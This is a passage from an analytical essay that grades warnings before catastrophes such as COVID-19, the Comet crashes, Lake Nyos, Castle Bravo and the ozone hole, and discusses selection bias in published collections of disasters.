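In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service and local bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch the virus and 200,000 to 400,000 people could die. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), which officials finished in 2017 but did not publish for three years, concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Local officials doubted that care homes and other social services could take the patients hospitals planned to discharge. The United Kingdom later recorded more than 200,000 deaths involving COVID-19, and care homes were among the worst-hit places.

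Accounts conflict on what the government did next. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that it accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on them "have been taken forward". Lambert, in *Video shows key UK official in 2016 anticipating “a pandemic”*, repeats the New Statesman's earlier report that the plans had been "tested and failed" and that nobody rewrote them. An official document in the evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches the 22 lessons to work that was supposed to address them. So officials did respond, but actions "taken forward" may be far from finished, and the two main programmes were both about influenza.

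The US government ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Its imaginary influenza virus began in China and spread by air travel. Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a repost of a New York Times report, gives the projected toll as 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million hospitalized and 586,000 dead. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans in its first three years, so the projection was about the right size. But the Department of Health and Human Services completed its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* only in October 2019, and the final report is dated January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

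The most general of these warnings was *A World at Risk*, published in September 2019 by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up. The report warned of a "very real threat" that a respiratory pathogen would kill 50 to 80 million people, a figure based on a repeat of the 1918 influenza. The WHO later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the board's figure was roughly three to five times too high. The board had noticed the bias towards influenza, writing that there had been very little progress on treatments and vaccines for other respiratory pathogens.

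It also listed specific measures, such as more capacity to manufacture vaccines and a system for sharing the genomes of new pathogens. It cited estimates that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person a year. But its deadline for progress was September 2020, so a government that followed the advice fully could still have been unprepared in March 2020.

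### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Hallett's first report, in July 2024, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). She criticised officials for planning only for influenza and thought better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage (The Independent, *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*).

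The government's 2017 National Risk Register put the possible deaths from pandemic influenza at 20,000 to 750,000, but those from any other new infectious disease at no more than about 100. Coronaviruses fell into the second category, so the register was reassuring about them.

Much of what a country needs for influenza is also useful against a coronavirus, including hospital beds, protective equipment and plans for handling the dead. The larger problem was that the planners had not really tried to stop the virus. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, with a vaccine on order, so it skipped the detection and assessment phases. It tested how officials would treat the sick and cope with rising demand. In 2020, a government could probably have done the most good in those early weeks.

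Someone planning for a repeat of SARS would have made a different mistake. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Jeremy Farrar, who ran the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, explained that people with SARS seldom spread it without symptoms, so isolating the sick ended the chain of infection. COVID-19 was different. If each patient infects R other people, and a share s of those infections happen before symptoms begin, then isolating everyone the moment they fall ill still leaves

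R × s

new infections per patient. The epidemic shrinks only if this is below 1. Xi He and colleagues estimated in April 2020 that s was about 44% for COVID-19. With R at 2.5, a typical early estimate, perfect isolation of the sick would leave 1.1 new infections per patient, and the epidemic would keep growing. For SARS, the result would have been close to zero.

But a small further reduction would have been enough. Health workers can achieve it by tracing a patient's contacts and quarantining them before they become ill, or by getting everybody to meet a little less often. South Korea controlled its first large outbreak in the spring of 2020 with widespread testing and tracing. Containment was therefore still possible, although spread before symptoms made the SARS approach inadequate on its own.

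The Global Health Security Index was another source of reassurance. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, ranked 195 countries by their ability to handle epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, and both later had very high death tolls. New Zealand, in 35th place, had only a few dozen deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths are a rough test of the index, because rich countries have older populations and count their dead more completely, and New Zealand is remote. Still, the ranking measured laws, laboratories and plans better than it measured whether leaders would use them in time. The index also reported that no country was fully prepared, but politicians could quote the ranking without that warning.

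### From the first alerts to the lockdowns

News of the outbreak spread quickly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned of it on 30 December 2019, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). The next day Wuhan's health authority reported 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. On 3 January England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, forwarded a bulletin about the cases to the chair of a group that advises the government on new viruses, and asked him to pass on any "whispers" from colleagues in China. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reproduces the email.

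These first alerts score 0 because they reported a cluster of illness without saying what it might become, which makes them signs in Meyer and Otto's sense. But Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a report from Wuhan he read around 8 January already seemed to him to contain evidence that a pandemic was under way.

On 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. Its expert committee thought countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated them, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. The declaration named the virus and a set of measures, and it reached every government. It scores 2 because the committee did not indicate how many people might die.

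Governments used the next six weeks very differently. The United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty, so laboratories could not test widely for most of February. The Senate committee's Democratic majority later judged that the initial federal response "did not reflect the severity of the crisis". Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, called February "a lost month" in Britain. All four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, and that their system for testing and tracing was inadequate. On 10 March Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, was still trying to get a paper on the timing of restrictions to the prime minister, according to evidence put to England's chief medical officer at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

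The government announced stricter measures on 16 March and a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett thinks that if the measures of 16 March had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. She also cites evidence that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure must come from a model of what would have happened, so its precision is misleading, but a large effect is plausible when an epidemic doubles every few days.

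### Was it a failure of prediction?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that officials and journalists failed by waiting for proof, and that people were wrong to blame poor prediction instead. The pandemic was hard to predict, he wrote, and even the best forecasters missed it. On 20 February 2020, the superforecasters recruited by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had outperformed intelligence analysts, gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later. The stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier. Alexander thought a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have been enough to start preparing, and that the situation in Wuhan in February made a much lower estimate hard to justify.

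Alexander's best example is Kelsey Piper, a journalist who wrote on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic". Her prediction was wrong, but she also rightly told people to prepare for such a pandemic.

His first premise is weaker than it looks. The 3% was the forecast chance that reported cases, already about 76,000 on 20 February, would pass 200,000 by a particular day, not the chance of a pandemic. The case count also depended partly on how many people were tested. Some specialists rated the danger much higher than the forecasters did. On 6 February the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, told colleagues in a message that the government's chief scientist thought the virus was probably out of control and would sweep the world. *A failure of prediction?*, an anonymous reply to Alexander, similarly objected that forecasters put the chance of a pandemic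 below 5% in early February and could have put it far higher on what they knew.

His second premise, that a low probability was enough to justify action, holds up better. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had estimated that a severe pandemic would cost nearly 5% of the world's annual output. A precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss (K / L), so even a 3% chance of such a pandemic would justify spending up to 0.15% of annual output to prevent it. Even without counting lives, that is about £3 billion for Britain, enough to buy a lot of testing and protective equipment.

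The argument does not extend as easily to lockdowns. A month-long lockdown that cut output by a fifth would cost about 1.7% of a year's output. On economic grounds alone, that is worth paying only if the chance of disaster is at least one in three. The threshold is much lower if deaths are counted too, but a month's closure might only have delayed the epidemic. For expensive measures, it therefore mattered whether the chance of disaster was 3% or 50%.

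Britain's response that autumn is a better test. By September 2020 everyone knew the virus was dangerous, scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic, and the data were much better. If bad predictions had been the main problem in February, ministers should have acted promptly this time. In England they again acted late, which Hallett calls "inexcusable". Scotland moved faster with strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn, so prompt action was possible.

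This supports Alexander, though failures of prediction are hard to separate from failures to act in February. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, quotes the inquiry's finding that Boris Johnson failed to appreciate the urgency because of "his optimism that it would amount to nothing". That optimism was a bad prediction, even if his scientific advisers predicted well.

Acting on 10% risks also means preparing for many pandemics that never come. Alexander notes that Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who urged people early to prepare for COVID-19, had made a similar case about Ebola in 2014. She cited a CDC prediction of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. He does not count this against her, because she had said only that it might happen and because such alarms may have helped contain the outbreak. The 1976 swine flu programme fits his argument less well.

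### The grades

| Warning | Specificity | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2007 | 2 | Doubtful, it depends on the virus's origin |
| Menachery and colleagues, 2015 | 2 | Doubtful, vaccines would have taken years |
| Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | 3, or 2 if the virus must match | Partly, for hospitals and care homes |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | 3, or 2 on the same ground | Doubtful, the findings came too late |
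| *A World at Risk*, 2019 | 2, or 1 if it must name the virus | No, its deadlines were too late |
| Alerts of late December 2019 | 0 (signs) | No |
| WHO declaration, January 2020 | 2 | Yes |
| UK worst-case scenario, early 2020 | 3 | No, it proposed no measure |

By 30 January the virus had killed 170 people in China, more than the threshold of 50 deaths. Strictly, the declaration came after the catastrophe had begun, so only the long-range warnings count. On that reading, COVID-19 scores 2 and was a surprise in mechanism, because officials who had carried out every recommendation from Cygnus would have been ready to treat a wave of influenza patients but not to test for a coronavirus and trace contacts.

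This seems too strict. More than 99.9% of the deaths were still to come, and most governments had several weeks to act on broadly correct advice. COVID-19 is better classed as an unheeded warning with a score of 3.

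## Finding catastrophes that came without warning or by an unforeseen mechanism

Every catastrophe graded so far scores at least 2, but most are famous partly because somebody had warned of them. Cases without a warning are harder to find. An official inquiry has to say whether anyone could have prevented the disaster, so its staff look for warnings that nobody acted on. If they find none, they may not mention having looked. People who gave a warning also have more reason to come forward than people who foresaw nothing.

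Writers who collect disasters select them in the same way. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* opens with air and space disasters that well-placed observers had seen coming. A list of crashes that surprised everybody would be less interesting to read. Academics have a similar habit. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner found that unheeded warnings had preceded the man-made disasters he studied. According to *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010), most later researchers accepted this and tried to explain why people miss the warnings. Researchers who assume there is always a warning will seldom look for disasters that had none.

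Before recording a zero, a grader should therefore search about as hard as the investigators of a famous disaster would. It helps to start with whatever investigators wrote about earlier, smaller events of the same kind, then move on to specialist journals and newsletters, manufacturers' bulletins, regulators' files and papers that journals rejected. The grader has to search for terms that people used at the time. If no warning turns up, the entry should read "none found", with a note of where the grader looked.

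How much a fruitless search proves depends on how thorough it was. Suppose that 80% of catastrophes had a warning, and that a search finds an existing warning half the time. After finding nothing, the chance that there was a warning anyway is still

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67%

If the search would find 95% of existing warnings, the chance falls to 17%.

### Two airliners that passed their fatigue tests

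The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. Two broke up after leaving Rome, on 10 January and 8 April 1954, killing 56 people in total. Pressurizing the cabin on each flight stretched it slightly, and cracks grew from the corners of its windows and other openings until it burst.

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin for metal fatigue. A test section lasted about 18,000 cycles of pressure before it failed, which seemed to leave a wide margin. The two Comets that crashed had made roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier used the same section for a strength test, at up to twice the normal pressure. This permanently stretched the metal around the corners of the windows and made it much more resistant to fatigue than the metal in an ordinary Comet.

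After the January crash the airline BOAC grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to deal with every cause they could think of, particularly fire. The planes returned to service on 23 March, and the second crash came sixteen days later. A Comet had also broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, but a storm seemed to explain it.

Engineers in the 1950s knew that metal fatigue could destroy aircraft, and Nevil Shute's 1948 novel *No Highway* was about it. This general knowledge scores 1. No known document from before the crashes warned that the Comet's cabin would fail early, so the case counts as a surprise in mechanism.

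Downer's main example is a later airliner, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot length of cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. The rush of air swept a flight attendant to her death, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels bounded by "tear straps", so that a crack would open a single flap and let the air out safely. Its engineers had tested this by driving 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage. They had also pressurized another section 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as the aircraft was designed for, without producing a major crack.

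That section was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had made almost 90,000 short flights in salty air, and the glue between its overlapping panels had failed in places. Small cracks formed at many neighbouring rivets and then suddenly joined into one long crack that the tear straps could not stop.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a technological assumption that turns out to be false although people had good reasons to believe it. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several trivial faults combine in a way nobody could have predicted. A particular normal accident will probably never recur, and engineers learn little from it, whereas an epistemic accident is likely to recur in every aircraft of the same design until someone corrects the belief. Epistemic accidents are also more likely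 where the technology is new. He argues that before either kind of accident, people have no warning that they could tell apart from the ordinary imperfections of a working machine.

However, some signs were visible before the Aloha accident. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* sets out the history of the joints. Boeing told airlines to inspect them for corrosion in 1972, and for fatigue cracks in 1974, before anyone had found such a crack in service. In 1987, after airlines had found several, Boeing issued an alert covering all the joints of this type. The FAA then made inspection compulsory for only one pair of joints, which did not include the one that failed. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but told nobody until after the accident.

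The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the damage. Board member Jim Burnett thought the real issue was that the FAA had not followed through on Boeing's alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

Both sides are partly right. The belief about tear straps fits Downer's definition, and the FAA agrees that tests and experience had seemed to confirm it. But inspectors who followed the 1987 alert would probably have found the cracks even without knowing how quickly they could join up. Downer says his argument does not depend on Aloha, and the Comet is arguably a better example. The DC-10 cargo door, which he also mentions, is a weaker example than Aloha because Applegate had predicted in writing that an aircraft would be lost.

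Boeing's alert scores 2 and was actionable, so the Aloha accident counts as a case of an unheeded warning. But it falls below the threshold for a catastrophe because it caused only one death and the loss of an old 737.

### The lake that had already killed people elsewhere

On the night of 21 August 1986, a cloud of carbon dioxide burst from Lake Nyos, a deep crater lake in north-west Cameroon. The gas, which is heavier than air, flowed down the valleys and suffocated 1,746 people, according to Eos. Kling, Clark and colleagues found no sign of significant direct volcanic activity in *The 1986 Lake Nyos Gas Disaster in Cameroon, West Africa* (1987). The gas came from magma far below and had been building up in the bottom water, where pressure kept it dissolved. In most lakes, seasonal changes mix the layers and let gas escape, but the bottom water of Lake Nyos hardly ever moved. Something,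 perhaps a rockslide, pushed some of that water upwards. As the pressure on it fell, bubbles formed and dragged up more water behind them.

The same thing had happened two years earlier at Lake Monoun, about 60 miles away, where 37 people died. Haraldur Sigurdsson, a volcanologist at the University of Rhode Island, investigated in March 1985. When he hauled up a sample from deep in the lake, the lid popped off the bottle. His team correctly concluded that carbon dioxide had built up slowly, the lake had overturned, and the gas had suffocated the victims. A Smithsonian bulletin, reprinted in USGS's *Volcanic Lakes and Gas Releases*, summarized this explanation in August 1985, a year before Nyos.

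This explained a past event, so it was a sign but not yet a warning. The better candidate is a paper that Sigurdsson sent to the journal Science. Smithsonian magazine's *Defusing Africa's Killer Lakes* (2003) reports that the paper described "a hitherto unknown natural hazard" that could wipe out entire towns, and that Science rejected it as far-fetched a few months before Nyos. The abstract of *Gas Bursts from Cameroon Crater Lakes* (1988) has almost the same phrase, "hitherto unrecognized natural hazard", so the journalist may have taken the wording from a text written after Nyos. According to an Austin American-Statesman report after the disaster, Sigurdsson had also written in his university's magazine that such events were extremely rare and required "highly unusual lake chemistry", which would have reassured a Cameroonian official who read it.

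The obvious measure was to test other deep crater lakes. George Kling had sampled Nyos in 1985 for his doctorate, but he had no boat and could sample only from the shore. The shallow water showed no sign of the gas. A bottle lowered from a dinghy would probably have revealed it. Making the lake safe would have been harder, since engineers did not start permanently venting the gas until 2001. The government could have moved people away, although families returned even after the 1986 disaster.

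Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, claims that very few hazards should take risk analysts by surprise, because almost all have either happened before in some form or nearly happened. Nyos fits this claim, but the precedent was useful only to someone who had heard about Monoun and believed Sigurdsson. Woo also points out that the less damage an event does, the less attention people pay to it.

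Lake Nyos scores 3 if the magazine describes Sigurdsson's paper accurately and a warning about "Cameroon's crater lakes" is specific enough. It scores 0 if the surviving documents count only as signs rather than warnings. A score of 0, which classes the disaster as unpredicted, seems closer to the truth because there is no evidence that anyone who could have moved the villagers knew they were in danger.

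Monoun was the first event of this kind that scientists recognized, but the count excludes it because it killed fewer than 50 people. If new hazards often appear first in a small event, a death threshold will remove many unwarned cases and keep the larger repeats that follow, which raises the share of counted cases that had warnings.

### A reaction left out of the yield

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The lighter one, lithium-6, produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and the tritium then fuses. The designers treated the other 60% of the lithium, lithium-7, as inert. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7:

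⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This made extra tritium (³H) and released the neutron again, so there was more fusion, and more fission in the bomb's uranium casing. Fallout landed on 64 people on Rongelap Atoll, other islanders, American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Most of the people on Rongelap had radiation burns, so the event probably passes the threshold for serious injuries.

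Nobody is known to have predicted the yield of the Bravo test. But the danger from fallout was familiar, and the US Navy had moved Rongelap's people away before much smaller tests in 1946. According to a Defense Nuclear Agency history of the operation, forecasters at a briefing about seven hours before Bravo reported that winds at 20,000 feet were blowing towards Rongelap. The commanders went ahead without evacuating the atoll. If fallout is roughly proportional to yield, a 6-megaton explosion in the same wind would still have brought Rongelap 40% as much fallout.

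The wind report scores 2 because its audience knew what it meant, and evacuation or a delay would have worked at either the predicted or the actual yield, so Bravo counts as an unheeded warning. A stricter grader would call the report a sign rather than a warning. The only warning left would be the general knowledge that fallout is dangerous, which scores 1, and Bravo would count as a catastrophe with an unforeseen mechanism.

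### Ozone

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in Nature about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, which was why manufacturers liked them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would therefore drift upwards until ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine atoms. The chlorine would then attack ozone in a cycle:

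Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules. That September the two men estimated that if manufacturers kept releasing CFCs at the same rate, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13% of its ozone. They called for a ban.

The second step of the cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere. Models based on the cycle predicted that most of the ozone loss would occur around 40 kilometres up, over many decades. The predicted total kept changing as chemists remeasured the reactions. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A minister following these reports would have thought by 1984 that the problem was getting smaller.

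Governments did part of what Molina and Rowland had asked for. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again. In March 1985 countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide ban on most spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity.

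Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that October ozone levels above their Halley station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The official forecast had been for a worldwide loss of a few per cent at some point in the next century.

Shigeru Chubachi, who worked at Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica, had presented unusually low ozone readings at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. NASA's satellite had also measured the hole. NASA's software marked the readings as suspect, and scientists were still checking them when Farman's paper came out. The popular story that the software deleted them as impossible is wrong. The Syowa and NASA readings were evidence of a loss already under way, so they score 0 as a warning.

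The hole came about through chemistry that the forecasting models left out. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter the air gets cold enough, at about −78°C, for thin clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles the two compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

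When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, which attack ozone through a different cycle from Molina and Rowland's. In this cycle, two molecules of ClO combine, and sunlight breaks up the combined molecule. It needs no free oxygen atoms, so it works at the lower heights where theirs hardly operates. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the reactions on clouds in 1986, and Luisa and Mario Molina described the new cycle in 1987.

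The Montreal Protocol, agreed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Researchers were still flying aircraft into the ozone hole to test whether chlorine was responsible, and some scientists blamed winds or the solar cycle. The negotiators therefore relied mainly on older forecasts of gradual global ozone loss, although news of the hole must have added to the pressure. After the flights confirmed that chlorine was the cause, governments amended the treaty in 1990 and 1992 to phase out CFCs.

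A ban on CFCs designed for the wrong mechanism also worked for the real one, because CFCs that are never released cannot supply chlorine to either cycle. The error mattered more for timing. A predicted loss of a few per cent over a century seemed to leave time to wait for better data, and governments waited. Scientists usually treat the ozone layer as recovered when chlorine returns to its 1980 level. A worldwide ban in the mid-1970s would probably have kept chlorine near that level and prevented most of the hole. In its 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization projected that ozone over Antarctica would recover in about 2066.

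Deaths from ozone loss are spread over decades and can only be modelled. Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated in Nature in 1996 that, even under the strengthened treaty, skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe would peak at almost 10% above their earlier level. That implies well over 50 deaths.

Molina and Rowland's warning scores 3, or 2 if the mechanism must match. With a score of 3, the case counts as an unheeded warning, because for more than a decade governments did clearly less than the two chemists had called for. With a score of 2, it counts as a surprise in mechanism. The higher score is more convincing because the measure they proposed would have dealt with the danger.

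| Case | Best candidate for a warning | Specificity | Actionable | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | General writing on metal fatigue | 1 | No | Surprise in mechanism |
| Aloha 243, 1988 | Boeing's alert, 1987 | 2 | Yes | Unheeded, but below the threshold |
| Lake Nyos, 1986 | Sigurdsson's rejected paper | 0 or 3 | No | Unpredicted, or unheeded |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Wind report before the test | 2 or 1 | Yes | Unheeded, or surprise in mechanism |
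| Ozone hole, 1985 | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | 3 or 2 | Yes | Unheeded, or surprise in mechanism |

### When a mistaken warning still helps

A warning that gets the mechanism wrong can still be useful, depending largely on where in the causal chain its recommended measure acts. A ban on CFCs acts at the start, before any chlorine reaches either cycle. Moving people off Rongelap acts at the end and protects them whatever made the fallout so heavy. The changes to the Comet after January 1954 acted in the middle, on possible causes such as fire, and left the cabin as weak as before. Higher floodwalls on weak clay in New Orleans would have had the same problem, as did much of the influenza planning before COVID-19.

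Suppose the path described in a warning accounts for a share q of the total danger. If a measure removes a share e of the danger on that path and a share f of the danger on all the others, then it removes

q × e + (1 − q) × f

of the whole. A narrow measure that is 90% effective on a path with 20% of the danger, and useless elsewhere, removes 18% of the total. A broad measure that is only 50% effective, but works on every path, removes 50%. The less sure people are about the mechanism, the better broad measures look. They often cost more, though. Banning CFCs meant replacing an industry's products, whereas inspecting a row of rivets takes a few hours.

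The value of f can also be negative. After September 11, airlines fitted strong cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out behind one of these doors and flew into a French mountainside, killing 150 people. Woo notes that a pilot on a Mozambican airliner had done the same thing in November 2013, and that airlines began requiring two crew members in the cockpit only after the Germanwings crash.

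## Counting across published collections of disasters

Eleven of the disasters graded so far meet the threshold for a catastrophe and have more than a provisional score. The table lists the more convincing reading first, except for September 11 and Katrina, where neither reading is clearly more convincing.

| Catastrophe | Specificity | Actionable warning | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet crashes, 1954 | 1 | No | Surprise in mechanism |
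| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 2 or 1 | Yes | Unheeded, or surprise in mechanism |
| DC-10 crash near Paris, 1974 | 3 | Yes, through the FAA | Unheeded |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | 3 or 2 | Yes | Unheeded, or surprise in mechanism |
| Challenger, 1986 | 3 or 2 | Yes | Unheeded |
| Lake Nyos, 1986 | 0 or 3 | No | Unpredicted, or unheeded |
| September 11, 2001 | 2 or 3 | Disputed | Surprise in mechanism, or unheeded |
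| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 2 or 3 | For evacuation | Surprise in mechanism, or unheeded |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | 3 or 2 | Partly | Unheeded, or surprise in mechanism |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 3 or 2 | Probably | Unheeded, or surprise in mechanism |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 3 or 2 | Yes | Unheeded, or surprise in mechanism |

On the high readings, ten of the eleven cases had an unheeded warning, while on the low readings only Challenger and the DC-10 did. Settling every dispute still wouldn't show how often catastrophes in general follow unheeded warnings, because the share depends on which cases were chosen. Seven were included because somebody had famously warned of them, and the other four (the Comet, Lake Nyos, Castle Bravo and the ozone hole) because it looked as if nobody had.

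To estimate how often catastrophes were preceded by warnings, we need cases chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on whether there were warnings. Most published collections of disasters don't meet this requirement.

### Collections built around warnings

Clarke and Eddy's seven cases fail this test completely, because the two men looked for disasters in which someone's warning had been ignored. For a 2015 book, Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette, who studied risk management at ETH Zurich, collected about 25 disasters in which people had concealed information about risks. The collection includes the Vajont dam disaster of 1963, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl, Enron's bankruptcy and the Red Army's unreadiness for the German invasion of 1941.

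For the research that the book draws on, Chernov and Sornette looked briefly at hundreds of disasters from the past century or so and selected 45 in which failures to pass on risk information "played a dominant role" in causing the disaster or making it worse (Chernov 2015, *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*). Chernov claims only that people distorted information before and during "some" major disasters, a much weaker claim than a reader might infer from 25 examples in a row.

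His rule also lets in cases without a warning, because it covers information that people withheld after a disaster had begun and dangers that staff knew about but may never have described in writing. On 17 August 2009 the rotor of a turbine shot out of its housing at Sayano-Shushenskaya, Russia's largest hydroelectric station. Water flooded the turbine hall and 75 workers died. Vibration had gradually weakened the bolts on the turbine's cover. A similar accident had happened at the Nurek station in Soviet Tajikistan in 1983, but the ministry in charge told engineers at other stations little about it. The managers at Sayano-Shushenskaya had known for months that the turbine was vibrating abnormally but did not tell head office.

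The head office of RusHydro, the station's owner, had suspected it was missing things like this. After Chernov gave a training session to RusHydro executives in 2007, a senior manager asked him privately what to do when subordinates would not supply credible information. The company had already told its security service to gather information on the stations independently, but it missed the vibrations too. This is a clear failure of communication, but it scores 0 as a warning unless someone who knew about the vibrations wrote that the turbine might break loose.

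In *Causes of Failures in Intra-Organizational Risk Transmission*, a chapter of their book *Don't Tell the Boss!*, Chernov, Sornette and colleagues (2022) found one failure of internal risk reporting in 18 of 20 disasters, or 90%. This is the figure that sounds most like a share of disasters preceded by warnings. The 18 include the DC-10, Challenger, Fukushima, the Great Chinese Famine, the collapse of the Banqiao dam and the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

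The 18 cases share a fault in how people inside an organization passed on information, which can occur whether or not anyone wrote down what might happen, so they don't show that 90% of disasters had warnings. We should also expect a high figure because the book is about disasters in which some staff knew of the danger and the people in charge did not. Chernov's thesis had already listed more than 30 recurring causes of such failures, and the more causes a researcher checks for, the more likely one of them is to fit nearly every case.

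We can put a rough number on the effect of selection. Suppose disasters with the failure were r times as likely to get into the book as disasters without it. Then

observed odds = r × true odds

The observed odds are 18 to 2, or 9 to 1. If r is 3, the true odds are 3 to 1, so the failure occurs in 75% of all disasters. If r is 9, it occurs in 50%. Nobody knows r, but values like these don't seem too high for a book on this subject. Barry Turner's 84 inquiry reports probably have the same problem to a lesser degree, since governments tend to hold inquiries when they suspect somebody was at fault.

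The collections also overlap, so when they agree, it is partly because they contain the same disasters. Fukushima is in Clarke and Eddy's book and in both of Chernov and Sornette's. The Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia is among the 18, and Clarke and Eddy have a chapter on mining disasters in the same state.

### A collection chosen for variety

Airmic, a British association of risk managers, commissioned *Roads to Ruin*, a study of corporate crises with a looser selection rule that did not require a case to have had a warning. Atkins, Fitzsimmons and Parsons wrote 18 case studies covering 23 events, all but one of which began in 2000 or later. They wanted a range of types, so they included explosions, frauds, faulty products and failed computer systems. They left out natural catastrophes, which hit many firms at once, and very recent crises such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill,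 because the facts were still uncertain.

Unheeded warnings appear anyway. At the bank Société Générale, 75 internal alerts between June 2006 and early 2008 should have led managers to Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorized trades, and the exchange he traded on had asked about his unusual patterns. Two years before Shell admitted overstating its oil reserves, its internal auditors pointed out that the company's bonus system could encourage staff to exaggerate them. An Enron employee wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared "a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked the company's lawyers to investigate, and they asked Arthur Andersen, the auditor that had helped create the accounting methods in question. The 75 alerts are closer to signs, but the Shell auditors and the Enron employee both named the company and the kind of trouble, so their warnings score at least 2.

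Other cases in the same collection apparently came without warning. At Great Heck in 2001, a driver fell asleep, and his vehicle ran off the road and down an embankment into the path of a train. Suppliers in China put sachets of a toxic chemical inside sofas sold by the British retailer Land of Leather, and Atkins and colleagues think the company could not have anticipated this very easily. The collection was chosen for variety and includes both warned and apparently unwarned cases, as it should, but it is no basis for estimating how often warnings preceded catastrophes. Atkins and colleagues concede that 23 events may be too few for robust conclusions, and many of the crises fall below the threshold for a catastrophe.

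### Eruptions
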